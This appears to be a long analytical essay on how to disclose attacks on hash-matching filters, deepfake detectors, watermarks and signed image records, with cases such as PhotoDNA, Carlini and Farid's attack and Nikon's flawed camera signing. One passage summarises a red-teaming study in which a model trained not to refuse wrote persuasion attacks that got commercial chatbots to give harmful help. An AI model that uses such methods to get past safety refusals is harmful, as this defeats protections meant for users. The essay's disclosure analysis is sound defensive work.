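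The Canadian director disagreed that client-side scanning would depend on secrecy. Disc players, locked phones and encrypted hard drives protect something on a device in its owner's hands, and breaking into an up-to-date iPhone is difficult. These examples show that a company can make a scanner hard to switch off, but not that it can stop people from studying it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash's neural network from an iPhone, and an offender who understood a copy could alter his pictures without touching the scanner on his own phone.

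A detection function installed on people's devices may still remain secret for a while. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrote their paper, people could run the version of NeuralHash that Apple put on Macs around the end of 2023, but nobody had worked out how it operated internally. But Apple had already cancelled its scanning plan, so few people had much reason to try. People would have far more reason if phones across Europe used the function to check private messages.

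A proposal for client-side scanning is a good reason to publish a white-box attack on the function it would use. Legislators can still reject the proposal, and if it went ahead, attackers would get the function anyway.

Platforms already use PhotoDNA on their servers, so an attack on it could help offenders evade today's filters, though it may also show legislators what would go wrong on phones. Attacking NeuralHash avoids this problem because Apple never used it to scan for abuse images. But supporters of the law could reply that they would choose a better function, so a test of PhotoDNA, the most widely used one, is more persuasive. Even then, researchers can publish the success rate and Microsoft's confirmation without making the method public.

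The legislative timetable is a reason to publish error rates quickly, because legislators can make little use of them after the vote. It is a poor reason to shorten an embargo on a working evasion method. Even if the talks on 8 December fail, the temporary rules will allow voluntary scanning until April 2028, and platforms will need effective filters throughout that time.

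## How much of an attack should be made public?

A legislator may need only an attack's success rate, while an engineer repairing a filter may need to run the attack. A researcher can help both by giving them different material, since there are several options between disclosing nothing and publishing everything.

Each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the researcher publishes | What defenders and other researchers gain | What it saves an attacker |
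|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Users and platforms can reconsider how far to rely on the system | Wondering whether an attack is possible |
| How often the attack works | They can judge how serious the flaw is | Time spent on less promising targets |
| The general method | Makers can check their own systems for the same weakness, and researchers can start on a defence | Most of the dead ends |
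| Full details | Other researchers can check the result and test defences against it | Most of the design work |
| Running code | Anyone can repeat the tests, and a maker can quickly see whether a repair works | The programming, and most of the skill |

### What each step adds

People deciding whether to use a system need to know only that it has a flaw. Royal Holloway's *Research reveals image based sexual abuse removal tools are vulnerable*, a university announcement of the attack on Take It Down's hashes, told users that reporting a picture already online might not significantly harm their privacy, but that reporting one before it appeared online was more of a concern. A teenager can use that advice without knowing how the attack reconstructs a picture from its hash.

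Even this much helps an attacker a little, since people search harder for an attack once they know that somebody has found one.

A platform can use a success rate to judge how serious an attack is only if the researcher also explains what counted as success. For example, the main NeuralHash evasion tests counted a single changed bit in the hash as a success. Explaining this gives an attacker very little help.

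Publishing an attack's general method lets other people start work on a defence. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes one called DualShield, for perceptual hash functions that use neural networks, and claims that it doesn't require redesigning or retraining the underlying model. The paper's references include the NeuralHash attack and several other published attacks, so public attack research probably helped. The references don't show whether anyone needed the attackers' code. DualShield may do nothing for platforms that rely on PhotoDNA, which uses conventional image processing instead of a neural network.

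The Glaze case is better evidence for the value of code. When the Glaze Project first tried to reproduce the attack on its tool, it got worse images than the attackers' own code did. A defender who works from a description can therefore underestimate an attack, and may wrongly think that a repair has stopped it.

### How much skill the attacker needs

Withholding an attack's code may not stop people who share abuse images from using the attack if its full details are published. Few of them are likely to be experts, but one skilled person can turn those details into code and give it to everybody else.

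Suppose 10 people could build an attack from the general method and 100 could build it from full details. Suppose also that each of them has a 1% chance in any month of building a tool and sharing it. If n people each have a chance q, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

That comes to about 10% in the first month if the researcher publishes the general method, and 63% if they publish full details. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why withholding the code may not help for long once many readers can write it.

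Equipment can be another obstacle to an attacker, though not to one targeting PhotoDNA. Deryck and colleagues report that their attacks run in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop.

### Four decisions about code

Struppek and colleagues published the source code for their attacks on NeuralHash so that others could reproduce the experiments and investigate existing and future hashing systems. Near the start of their paper, they condemn abuse material and say that they do not intend to provide instructions for bypassing filters. They were presumably sincere, but others could still use the code to bypass filters.

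The release still seems defensible because Apple had not turned on its scanning, and other people had already published programs for forging NeuralHash matches. The reference to future systems is more worrying, because code that helps researchers test a new hash function could also help someone attack it after platforms adopt it.

Researchers have benefited from public copies of NeuralHash. Struppek and colleagues rebuilt the function and compared their version with a separately extracted copy. The two differed by a single bit across the hashes of 100,000 pictures, which is good evidence that the results apply to Apple's real function. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also used public implementations to measure accidental errors, which would have been much harder if everybody who extracted the function had kept it private. This supports publishing the detector, but it doesn't show that anyone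 had to publish an attack on it.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel were more careful with their own material. They released no new datasets, trained models or other artifacts that could enable misuse, and offered their scripts to legitimate researchers on request, after an ethical review. This was cautious for a paper about accidental errors. The test photographs and both hash functions were already available, so a competent programmer could repeat the measurements without the scripts. Restricting access to the scripts probably did little to harm science or to give victims extra protection.

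In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested the safeguards that make three commercial language models refuse harmful requests. Another model wrote the attacks, and 4 of the 15 conversations ended with the tested model giving detailed help. He withheld the prompts that worked because he thought the exact wording could help malicious users without a matching benefit to research. He did not notify the companies because the prompts relied on general kinds of persuasion that other papers had already described.

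These two reasons are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording was useful enough to hide from attackers, it was probably useful enough to send to the companies, which would have required only an email.

The paper also lists the attacking model among the things it releases. Ordinary models often refuse to write attacks, and GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in preliminary tests. Owiredu-Ashley trained his own model to avoid these refusals, so anyone who has the model can generate new prompts and hardly needs the few he withheld. It is fairly demanding to run, though, since the experiment used four data-centre graphics cards. 15 conversations are also too few to show how dangerous the model is.

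His choice makes more sense as a decision about what to publish. He describes the testing software, including the attacking model, as the paper's primary scientific contribution. He could withhold the prompts and still have a paper, but withholding the software would have left him much less to publish.

Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reports that White Circle, an AI security company, said it would publish the code of a system that searches for ways past the filters of image generators. It wanted the makers of those generators to be able to reproduce its tests and strengthen their safeguards. That is a good reason to send them the code. Publishing it would also make it available to makers White Circle doesn't know about, but also to everyone who wants to misuse the generators. A security company gains publicity from such a release, so it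 is not a neutral judge of whether the release is worth the risk.

### Did withholding work for PhotoDNA?

Deryck and colleagues submitted their white-box paper to a preprint archive on 9 March 2026, and the archive approved it two days later. The paper mathematically described a function that behaves like PhotoDNA. According to CyberInsider, it left out some details for safety reasons. An outside programmer published the missing details before the end of the month.

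The details therefore stayed out of public view for at most 20 days. Someone may have worked them out sooner, and an offender who did would have had no reason to announce it. Three weeks was too short to replace PhotoDNA, but a platform could perhaps have added a human check, or a second hash function if it already had one.

Because the paper left out details, people who downloaded it on the first day did not get a complete attack, and the programmer had to understand the paper well enough to fill the gaps. But once one motivated reader had done this work and published it, nobody else had to repeat it. It is unclear whether the programmer's version works as well as the original.

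Withholding the mathematical description would probably have caused a much longer delay. Earlier work cited by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suggests that researchers were already using leaked PhotoDNA code in 2021. The code let people compute hashes but did not show how the function worked, and Deryck and colleagues call their description the first. Outsiders therefore had the code for more than four years before anyone published an explanation, while the programmer needed less than three weeks to fill the remaining gaps.

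This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Few people may have tried to explain the function before 2026, and someone may have succeeded without telling anyone. Still, it suggests that the researchers published the hardest part and withheld something much easier to replace.

Sending the description only to Microsoft and a few large platforms would have made evasion harder for offenders but also prevented independent experts from checking the mathematics.

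### How can anyone check a secret attack?

Scientists expect to be able to repeat each other's experiments. Many computer science conferences encourage this through artifact review, in which volunteers test a paper's code and data and award a badge if they work. A researcher who withholds an attack may have to give up the badge, and readers have to take more of the paper on trust.

Cryptographers have a long tradition of openness. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), a Montreal AI Ethics Institute report based on two workshops, notes that they share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. This works best before anyone depends on the system. Microsoft never published PhotoDNA's design, so public examination of its mathematics began only after platforms had relied on it for years.

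The institute recommended stricter requirements for publishing riskier research, and suggested that panels of outside experts could help with the decision. This would suit attacks on protective systems. A conference could let researchers publish a success rate without special justification, but ask for a strong justification before they release working code. The institute also wanted a record of papers rejected as too risky, which would let others check whether the panels were consistent.

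At least one conference, USENIX Security, has accepted a paper without full release. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's paper included a section explaining what they had withheld. Their main inputs were public and their results were fairly safe to repeat, so the exception was easy to allow. Reviewers would find it harder to decide if a paper's central claim depended on code that could help offenders.

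Artifact reviewers could confirm a paper's result by testing its code privately, without requiring the code to be published. Apple did something similar when it reproduced the NeuralHash results. Reviewers would have less reason than a company to favour either side, though each would be another person who could leak the code.

A researcher could also publish a set of altered but harmless pictures. A platform could run them through its filter and count how many it missed, without having the program that altered them. This is a good way to measure an existing weakness but a poor way to prove that a new defence works, because the pictures are fixed and an attacker can adapt to the defence, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did. People who build defences will therefore eventually need the attack method to test them.

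The remaining option is access on request. Whether it is a sensible compromise depends heavily on who answers the requests. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel do not say who would carry out the ethical review or what makes a researcher legitimate. Owiredu-Ashley asks researchers to contact him for the full material and offers summaries of two undisclosed test topics to "verified AI safety researchers", but doesn't explain how he would verify them. There seems to be no public record of how many people have asked in either case, or how many received anything.

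A university email address doesn't show what somebody will do with an attack. Each additional recipient also increases the chance of a leak. If 20 people receive the code and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. That risk may be acceptable when the recipients are building hash functions or running reporting hotlines, but it is harder to justify when they are merely curious.

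The authors may be the wrong people to control access to the attack code. They have to vet strangers in their spare time, and they may change jobs or stop answering email. A coordinator such as CERT/CC already handles sensitive reports for many companies, and might be better placed to keep the code and decide who needs it.

### Giving the maker more than the public

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) includes disclosure rules alongside a new method for checking, without generating any images, whether somebody has specialised an AI model to produce abuse images. Organisations may start using the method in partnership with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse.

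The team asks anyone who finds a vulnerability to report it privately, with a detailed description and a working demonstration. The report should include the flaw's immediate effect, whether a patch is known, and when the researcher plans to publish. The team promises to respond promptly and work with the researcher on a fix. It encourages publication after every current user has the patch, because it wants other researchers to learn from the flaw.

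These rules give the people repairing the system everything they need and withhold as much as possible from potential attackers until the repair is finished. They are also easier to follow than a general request for responsible behaviour, because researchers know what to send and where before finding a flaw.

Requiring every user to have the patch before publication is the weak point, because the team sets itself no deadline and one slow organisation could delay publication indefinitely. Asking researchers for their own timetable helps, since it gives the team a date to work towards. If some users are still unprotected by then, the researcher could publish that the flaw exists and how often the attack succeeds, but keep the working demonstration private until everyone has the patch.

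## Who should be told when an image-forensics detector can be fooled?

Many image-forensics detectors come from a published paper or a free download, and nobody keeps a list of who uses them, so a researcher who finds a flaw has no way to confirm that every user has a patch before publishing. A flaw also casts doubt on results that courts and newsrooms have already acted on, which a patch can't change.

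### What forensic detectors look for

Taking, editing and saving a photograph all leave traces in its pixels. If someone enlarges or rotates part of a picture, the software has to calculate new pixels from their neighbours. This resampling makes pixels predictable in a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. JPEG compression processes a picture in small square blocks, which leaves a different trace. A piece pasted in from another photograph may show signs of a different compression history.

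No two camera sensors respond to light in exactly the same way, so each adds its own faint noise pattern to every photograph. An examiner can compare the pattern in a disputed picture with the pattern from a suspect's camera.

AI image generators leave statistical marks in their pictures, partly because many of them build a large picture by enlarging a smaller one. Detectors usually learn these marks from large collections of real and synthetic pictures, and often do worse on pictures from generators not represented in the collection.

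Traces of processing in a picture don't show that anybody meant to deceive. Böhme and Kirchner (2012), in *Counter-Forensics*, distinguish an original picture, which comes straight from the camera, from an authentic one, which still represents the scene truthfully. A newspaper photograph that an editor has resized is authentic but no longer original. Detectors mostly find evidence about processing, and a person then has to judge whether the picture is authentic.

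### Who relies on the verdicts

*Media Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2016) describes the field's purpose as providing evidence for decisions, for example in court. Doctored photographs also appear in the news media, political campaigns and scientific journals, among other places (Farid, *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*). An insurer may want to check a claimant's photograph of a damaged car. Someone depicted in a faked intimate picture may need a detector's verdict to convince an employer or the police that it is fake.

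A warning helps some people more than others. A newsroom can correct a story, and a platform can rescan its stored pictures. Someone in prison because of a photograph needs a lawyer and a court to act on the warning, and may never hear that the detection method had a flaw.

### Why the field published its attacks

Researchers began attacking image forensics while the field was still young. In *Can we Trust Digital Image Forensics?*, Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues (2007) asked whether a forger could deliberately defeat it. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, described that work's attacks on two methods, one that identifies a camera by its sensor noise and one that detects resampling. An attacker could fool both by faking the traces they detect. FIDIS concluded that researchers should extend forensic methods to withstand attacks, or at least to detect them.

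Kirchner and Böhme (2007) showed how to resize or rotate parts of an image without leaving the repeating pattern. They tested the method on a batch of images and measured how much quality the images lost.

Böhme and Kirchner later set out the reasons for such work. Many forensic methods were easy to deceive because their designers had not planned for a clever forger. People needed to know this before trusting a picture because it had passed a forensic test. They compared attacks on forensics to cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, which cryptographers use to learn which codes are safe.

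They also argued that secrecy would fail because a conviction in a public court has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn the technique and might reveal it. This argument is strong for methods used in criminal trials, where a defendant should be able to challenge the evidence. It is weaker for a platform's filter, which the platform can run for years without explaining it to anyone.

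Some attacks on image-forensics detectors can protect people. Sensor noise can identify the person who took a photograph, so removing it could protect a whistle-blower. It could also protect an offender whose camera links him to abuse images, so publishing the technique helps both.

The comparison with codes has another weakness, because a court may have relied on a forensic method for years before anyone attacks it. Still, the people who attacked these methods also worked on repairs. *Countering Counter-Forensics* (Lai and Böhme, 2011) examines how to defend forensic methods based on JPEG compression.

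Forgers may also leave new traces while hiding old ones. If someone plants another camera's noise pattern in a picture, the real camera's pattern is still underneath, and a careful examiner may find it. Böhme, Freiling and colleagues (2009), in *Multimedia Forensics Is Not Computer Forensics*, argued more generally that a forger can't be sure of hiding every trace in a photograph, whereas perfect concealment is possible with ordinary computer files. If they are right, examiners may be able to catch a forgery years after it passed the first test.

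### Carlini and Farid's attack

By 2020 anyone could download a convincing portrait of a person who did not exist. An American high-school student used one to invent a candidate for Congress, and Twitter verified the account. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) tested whether the best detectors of such images could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Farid had earlier helped create PhotoDNA, which detects known images of child sexual abuse.

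The main target was an academic detector that was trained on one image generator's pictures but could recognise pictures from many others. Its score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it finds a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen real photograph. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
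| Strongest white-box attack | About 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Black-box attack | 0.96 | 0.22 |

A score of 0.22 means the detector usually rated a real photograph as more suspicious than an altered fake, which is much worse than guessing. For the black-box attack, Carlini and Farid built their own detector, which was less accurate than the target. Pictures made to fool their detector often fooled the target too, so keeping the target's inner workings secret would not have protected it.

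They also fooled a second academic detector, cutting its detection rate on one generator's pictures from 99% to 0%. They could make real photographs look fake too, but this required changing about seven times as many pixels.

They pointed out that a forger may not need any of this. A fake candidate can use almost any portrait, so someone who keeps uploading different ones will need ten attempts on average to get past a filter that catches 90% of fakes.

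Carlini and Farid thanked people who had built the two detectors for discussions and help in running them, so the makers knew about the work. Further notice was impractical because nobody could write to everyone who had a copy of the detectors. Carlini and Farid wrote that such attacks should not simply be considered a sport. They withheld their code to make misuse harder, "however marginally", which was a fair qualification because the paper explained the attacks in detail.

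Carlini and Farid's best argument for publishing was that a detector can create false security. If a platform's detector passes a fake, people may trust the picture more than if nobody had checked it. This argument depends on somebody using the detector, and they did not claim that anyone was. They also thought a detector that could be fooled was still worth having, because it would have made things harder for the student.

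*The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) reported that other researchers had extended the attacks to more detectors, though not yet to the more modern ones.

### Tests of commercial detectors

Companies now sell detection as an online service, so a researcher who finds a flaw can often report it to the company that runs the detector. Recent tests have found many flaws.

Some of these services fail without any attack. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly political fakes. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but every detector had trouble with this material.

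*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five named services on 79 fake pictures and 21 real ones, chosen to be difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, Neural Defend scored 0.88, TruthScan 0.32 and Hive 0.29. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because a detector that called every picture fake would have been right 79% of the time.

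Deshmukh and colleagues concluded that two of the services, Neural Defend and Reality Defender, could plausibly work without human review. That is far too strong a conclusion from 21 real pictures. Even if a service flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13%. They also ran each test only once, and said that the results should not be read as accuracy in everyday use.

Other tests used pictures or recordings altered to fool a detector. *RAID* (2025) tried altered images on Hive's and Sightengine's services and found signs that they fooled those too, but it used only 50 pairs of images and called the results preliminary.

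Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* that Hive's deepfake detector caught 85% of a set of fake faces at a strict setting. After the researchers altered the faces using ChatGPT or Gemini, it caught between 0% and 6%.

Hive could have acted on an early warning because it also sells a detector for wholly AI-generated pictures. At a looser setting, that detector caught between 63% and 94% of the altered faces. Using both detectors might therefore recover much of the loss, although a looser setting also produces more false alarms.

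In their ethics statement, Kim and colleagues discuss misuse at some length but don't mention telling Hive or the companies whose chatbots altered the pictures. They say they avoided step-by-step evasion strategies, but they also released code for reproducing the experiments. Notifying the companies privately would have taken very little effort. Deshmukh and colleagues advise buyers at length, but they don't mention notifying the five companies in discussing their results either. That omission matters less, because nobody learns a new attack from a failure rate on ordinary fakes.

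By contrast, *DeePen* (2025), a test of detectors for faked voices, withheld the companies' names because of confidentiality agreements. One simple alteration reduced the best-performing system's accuracy from 99% to about 78%, and another system tended to label recordings fake even without an attack. According to *DeePen*, journalists and government bodies use such services. Withholding the names spared the companies embarrassment, but a newsroom that pays for the worst service can't tell from the results.

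Coordinated disclosure would serve the companies' customers better, as long as the researchers eventually published each company's name and failure rate. Each company knows who its customers are and can change its service for all of them at once.

### When there is nobody to notify

A detector that anyone can download has no single owner who can fix every copy. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors, 24 of which were free to download. The researchers who built such a detector may have moved to other work, and even if they release a better version, old copies will keep running. Some copies may be inside companies' products, whose users don't know which detector produced the verdict.

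Privately notifying the researchers who built the detector is still worthwhile, because they can spot mistakes in the attack and put a warning on the download page. An embargo does much less good here, because most users can learn of the flaw only from a public announcement. That announcement should list which verdicts are unsafe to rely on.

Forensic laboratories should hear before the public does, since they can stop using the method in open cases and start looking through closed ones.

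### Two hundred old cases

Suppose a laboratory has used one method in 200 past cases (an invented number) and learns that a forger could have made a fake pass as authentic.

The strength of a verdict depends on a ratio:

chance of this verdict if the picture is authentic ÷ chance of this verdict if it is fake.

Suppose the method passes 95% of authentic pictures and 5% of fakes. A pass is then 19 times as likely for an authentic picture as for a fake. If a picture seemed equally likely to be authentic or fake before the test, a pass makes it 95% likely to be authentic.

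Suppose one in five forgers used the attack and it always worked. The method would pass 24% of fakes, and the ratio would fall from 19 to about 4. The table shows the effect on each kind of verdict.

| Forgers who used the attack | Chance that a passed picture is authentic | Chance that a flagged picture is fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| One in five | 80% | 94% |
| Half | 64% | 90% |

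The attack makes manipulated pictures look real, so it badly weakens verdicts of "authentic" but hardly affects verdicts of "manipulated". An attack that makes real pictures look fake would mainly weaken verdicts of "manipulated". The laboratory needs to know which way the attack works before it can decide which verdicts to reopen.

It might sort its cases like this.

| Original verdict | Cases | What to do |
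|---|---|---|
| Authentic, and the picture may have decided the outcome | 30 | Notify both sides and retest at once |
| Authentic, with strong independent evidence for the picture | 90 | Notify both sides and retest if either asks |
| Manipulated | 60 | Notify both sides, and retest only if there is another reason for doubt |
| Inconclusive | 20 | Notify both sides, with no retest |

The laboratory should notify people in all 200 cases because it may be wrong about which pictures mattered. It examined a file and wrote a report, but may never have learned how a jury weighed that report.

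To retest a picture, an examiner can use a different method or look for traces of the attack. Finding the camera or an earlier copy of the picture is also worthwhile. Carlini and Farid thought the examiner gains an advantage over time, since defenders eventually learn how forgers worked. The examiner can use that knowledge only if somebody kept the original file.

A forger is less likely to have used an attack before anyone published it, but could have discovered it independently, so the date of the case can't rule the attack out.

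Only the laboratory knows which cases used the detector, so the researcher who found the flaw can't notify the parties. The laboratory should tell whoever commissioned each report, such as a prosecutor or an insurer. In criminal cases it should also write to the defence directly, because a prosecutor who won a conviction has an interest in deciding that the flaw didn't matter. If a platform or an employer used the detector's result against somebody, that organisation should tell that person.

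These letters would make an embargo hard to keep. If the laboratory writes to two parties in each case and each of the 400 recipients has a 1% chance of making the flaw public, there is about a 98% chance that somebody will. So the laboratory should assume the flaw's existence will become known and include in the letters only what the parties need. A defence expert may need the full attack to test a picture, and a judge can order the expert to keep it confidential.

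### What happened with hair and bite marks

Forensic scientists have had to reopen old cases before. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and testified that a hair from a crime scene matched a defendant's. DNA tests later cleared several people convicted partly on such testimony, and in 2012 the US government began a review. In April 2015 the FBI announced that the review had so far covered 268 trials in which examiners' testimony had helped the prosecution, and that examiners had made invalid statements in 257 of them.

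Those errors gave the 257 defendants a reason to ask for a review of their cases, though they did not prove the defendants innocent, since many cases had other evidence. The Justice Department promised to notify the defendants, and the FBI offered free DNA testing in some cases.

The review was possible because one laboratory held records of its cases. The FBI had also trained hundreds of state and local examiners, and finding their cases was much harder. A downloadable forensic detector creates the same problem on a larger scale, because its makers did not train its users and may not know they exist.

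Bite-mark comparison failed in a different way. Examiners claimed to match a mark on a victim's skin to a suspect's teeth, but research had never shown that they could do this reliably. In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that courts stop admitting such comparisons until research supported them, and it looked for old convictions that had relied on them.

A detector that someone can fool deserves a less sweeping response than bite-mark comparison, which was unreliable even when nobody tried to deceive the examiner. A test of sensor noise may work well on pictures that nobody has tampered with, and a court can ask, case by case, whether anyone had the skill and opportunity to attack the picture. A detector that does badly on ordinary fakes, as many did in Lin and colleagues' test, is more like bite-mark comparison.

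### Doubt about real photographs

Warning people about a weak detector can also help liars. Someone caught in a genuine photograph can call it a deepfake and cite research showing that detectors fail. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". People have already claimed that real pictures were deepfakes, and Lin and colleagues' collection includes some of those pictures.

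An unreliable detector can also help a liar claim that a real photograph is fake. One of the general-purpose AI models in Deshmukh and colleagues' test labelled all 21 real photographs as fake. Even with better tools, the liar can keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 10% of real pictures, the chance that at least one flags a given real picture is about 41%.

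An attack that makes real pictures look fake is even worse in this respect. Someone incriminated by a real photograph could alter a copy, run it through a detector and publish the false result. Investigators can guard against this by testing the earliest copy they can find. Platforms should hear about these attacks as promptly as they hear about attacks that make fake pictures look real.

None of this is a good reason to hide a detector's failures. If people learn of them only after a wrongful conviction or a famous fake, they may stop believing the detector's correct verdicts as well. But the wording of an announcement matters, because "Deepfake detectors don't work" helps anyone who wants to dismiss a photograph. It is more accurate, and less useful to a liar, to say that a particular detector misses a stated share of fakes after a certain kind of alteration, and that its verdicts of "manipulated"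 are mostly unaffected.

Newsrooms and courts can also rely less on the detector. Lin and colleagues used checks by journalists and fact-checkers, and then by their own reviewers, to decide which pictures in their collection were real. A witness or a second photograph from another angle is still good evidence after somebody has fooled the detector.

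## How are flaws in watermarks and signed image records disclosed?

A watermark or provenance record contains information about where a picture came from, added when the picture was made, whereas a forensic detector has to infer the origin. A company usually controls the mark and can act when a researcher reports a flaw, but how much it can do depends on the kind of mark. The operator of an AI image generator can change its watermark, but only in new pictures. A camera maker can cancel the certificate behind a signature, which also affects old pictures, including genuine ones.

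### How an invisible watermark works

The operator of an image generator uses one program to insert an invisible watermark and another to read it. The first program changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that carries a short message such as an identifying number. The second can usually recover the message even after someone resizes or compresses the image.

The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watermarks by who can read them. Some operators let only their own staff use the reading program, some license it to newsrooms or social media companies, and others offer it to everyone.

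The operator has to decide how many bits of the message must match for the program to report a watermark. In an invented example, the message has 100 bits and the threshold is 75. In a picture that never had a watermark, each bit has a 50% chance of matching. The table shows how often the program would report a watermark at that threshold, and what would happen if the operator lowered it to 65.

| Picture | Threshold of 75 bits | Threshold of 65 bits |
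|---|---|---|
| Watermarked, then altered so that each bit has a 20% chance of changing | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| Watermarked, then altered so that each bit has a 30% chance of changing | 16% | 88% |
| Never watermarked | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 570 |

An attacker only has to damage the watermark enough to bring it below the detection threshold, not erase it, so a published success rate should state that threshold. The operator can respond to an attack immediately by lowering the threshold, but a threshold of 65 bits would wrongly label about 1,760 of every million genuine photographs as AI-generated.

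Switching to a different watermark is a more lasting repair, and Young and colleagues advise operators to plan for this. Pictures already in circulation keep the old watermark, so the operator has to continue reading it to recognise them, even though attackers now know how to remove it.

### How a signed record works

Signing a photograph and checking it later takes four steps.

1. The camera computes an exact hash of the picture.
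2. It writes a record that contains the hash and some statements about the picture, such as the date and the camera model.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. A checking tool recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and confirms that it trusts whoever issued the certificate. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate since.

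If the picture passes, nobody has changed it since the camera signed it. The statements in the record could still be false.

Anyone can remove an image's signed record by taking a screenshot, and no patch will prevent that. Forging a record is harder, because the forger needs either a trusted key or a trusted device that will sign the wrong picture.

### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Nikon said it wanted to protect people from falsified images. Owners could request a certificate through the company's online service and load it onto the camera.

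A week later, on 3 September, a photographer named Adam Horshack discovered that the Z6III would sign a picture it hadn't taken. One of its shooting features accepted image data from another camera, and the Z6III then signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack got a real signature this way without breaking the cryptography.

He described the method that same day on the forums of DPReview, a photography website that also ran an article about it. In *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025), a thread on another forum, someone wondered whether Nikon knew about the flaw. Horshack answered that two news sites had asked the company for comment, so Nikon may have first heard about it from reporters.

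Nikon said it was investigating and pointed out that the feature was still in beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. A week later, Horshack published an AI-generated picture that his camera had signed. On 19 September Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* printed the email.

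Nikon acted quickly, but it couldn't stop the forgeries alone. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only kept new users from getting certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's service, which removed the certificate. Revocation should have exposed any forgeries, but the available tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced a tool to check, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic.

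The published method therefore still worked against ordinary checking tools on 22 September, 19 days after Horshack posted it. Neither PetaPixel nor heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* mentions anyone using it to deceive people. Few people could have done so, because it required a Z6III with a certificate.

### Should Horshack have waited?

There was a good case for warning people at once, because the feature was a week old and few had come to rely on it. One forum user welcomed the quick exposure for that reason, and Carlini gave the same argument for publishing promptly when a system is new.

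But Horshack could have given that warning without explaining the method, by announcing that the Z6III would sign pictures it hadn't taken and showing an example. That would have been enough for a newsroom to stop trusting the signatures. Nikon could then have revoked the certificates and contacted the developers of the checking tools before many other people knew how to forge a signature. The simplest version of the attack took little skill, so another owner might have worked it out within days of the announcement. Even a few days would have helped, because Nikon needed only two to suspend the service.

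His demonstrations were at least harmless. The first signed picture was a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" and the later one showed a pug flying an airliner. He also said he would release the software he had written to prepare the second picture. The software had ordinary uses, such as making composition guides for photographers, and with the certificates revoked, it would help a forger only against tools that didn't check for revocation.

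Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. In *Content Inauthentication*, the photography writer Thom Hogan thought the company should have immediately signed Horshack to a non-disclosure agreement so that he could test the repair and look for other flaws. Hiring the person who found the flaw is a sensible way to test a repair, but an open-ended promise of silence would be a mistake because photographers and newsrooms would need to know if he found another flaw. An agreement with a publication date would avoid this problem.

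Nikon has taken far longer to repair the flaw than it took to suspend the service. A 90-day embargo beginning on 3 September would have ended on 2 December 2025. The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Another camera update followed in October, and the list of changes in What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost as NX Tether gains new camera* includes no repair to the signing feature. Nikon could leave the flaw unrepaired for so long because it had turned the feature off. The operator of an abuse-image filter can't turn it off without letting abuse images through.

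### What happened to the genuine photographs

Nikon told users by email that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to genuine photographs as well as forgeries.

Suppose owners had signed 1,000 pictures, 10 of them forged. Revoking the certificates would withdraw the proof from the 990 genuine photographs as well as the 10 fakes. That would still be the right decision, because nobody could tell from a signature which pictures were fake. To prove that a picture was real, a photographer would need other evidence, such as the original file or a witness.

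An issuer can sometimes revoke more selectively. If a thief steals a key on a known date, the issuer can keep older signatures valid, provided that an independent service recorded when the camera made them. The Z6III had the flaw from the day its signing feature launched, so there were no earlier signatures to keep valid.

Nikon's decision caused relatively little disruption because the feature was so new. If photographers had used it for ten years, revocation would have cast doubt on all the news pictures signed in that time, and Nikon might have hesitated. Makers therefore have a strong reason to invite attacks on a signing system before many people depend on it.

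### Microsoft's report on weaknesses by category

Horshack published a working attack on one product, while Young and colleagues described the weaknesses of whole categories of technology in the report that Microsoft published in February 2026. For each kind of mark, they list the possible attacks and most of the available remedies. An attacker might, for example, forge a watermark or break into the operator's servers and steal the program that inserts it, but the descriptions are too general to serve as instructions.

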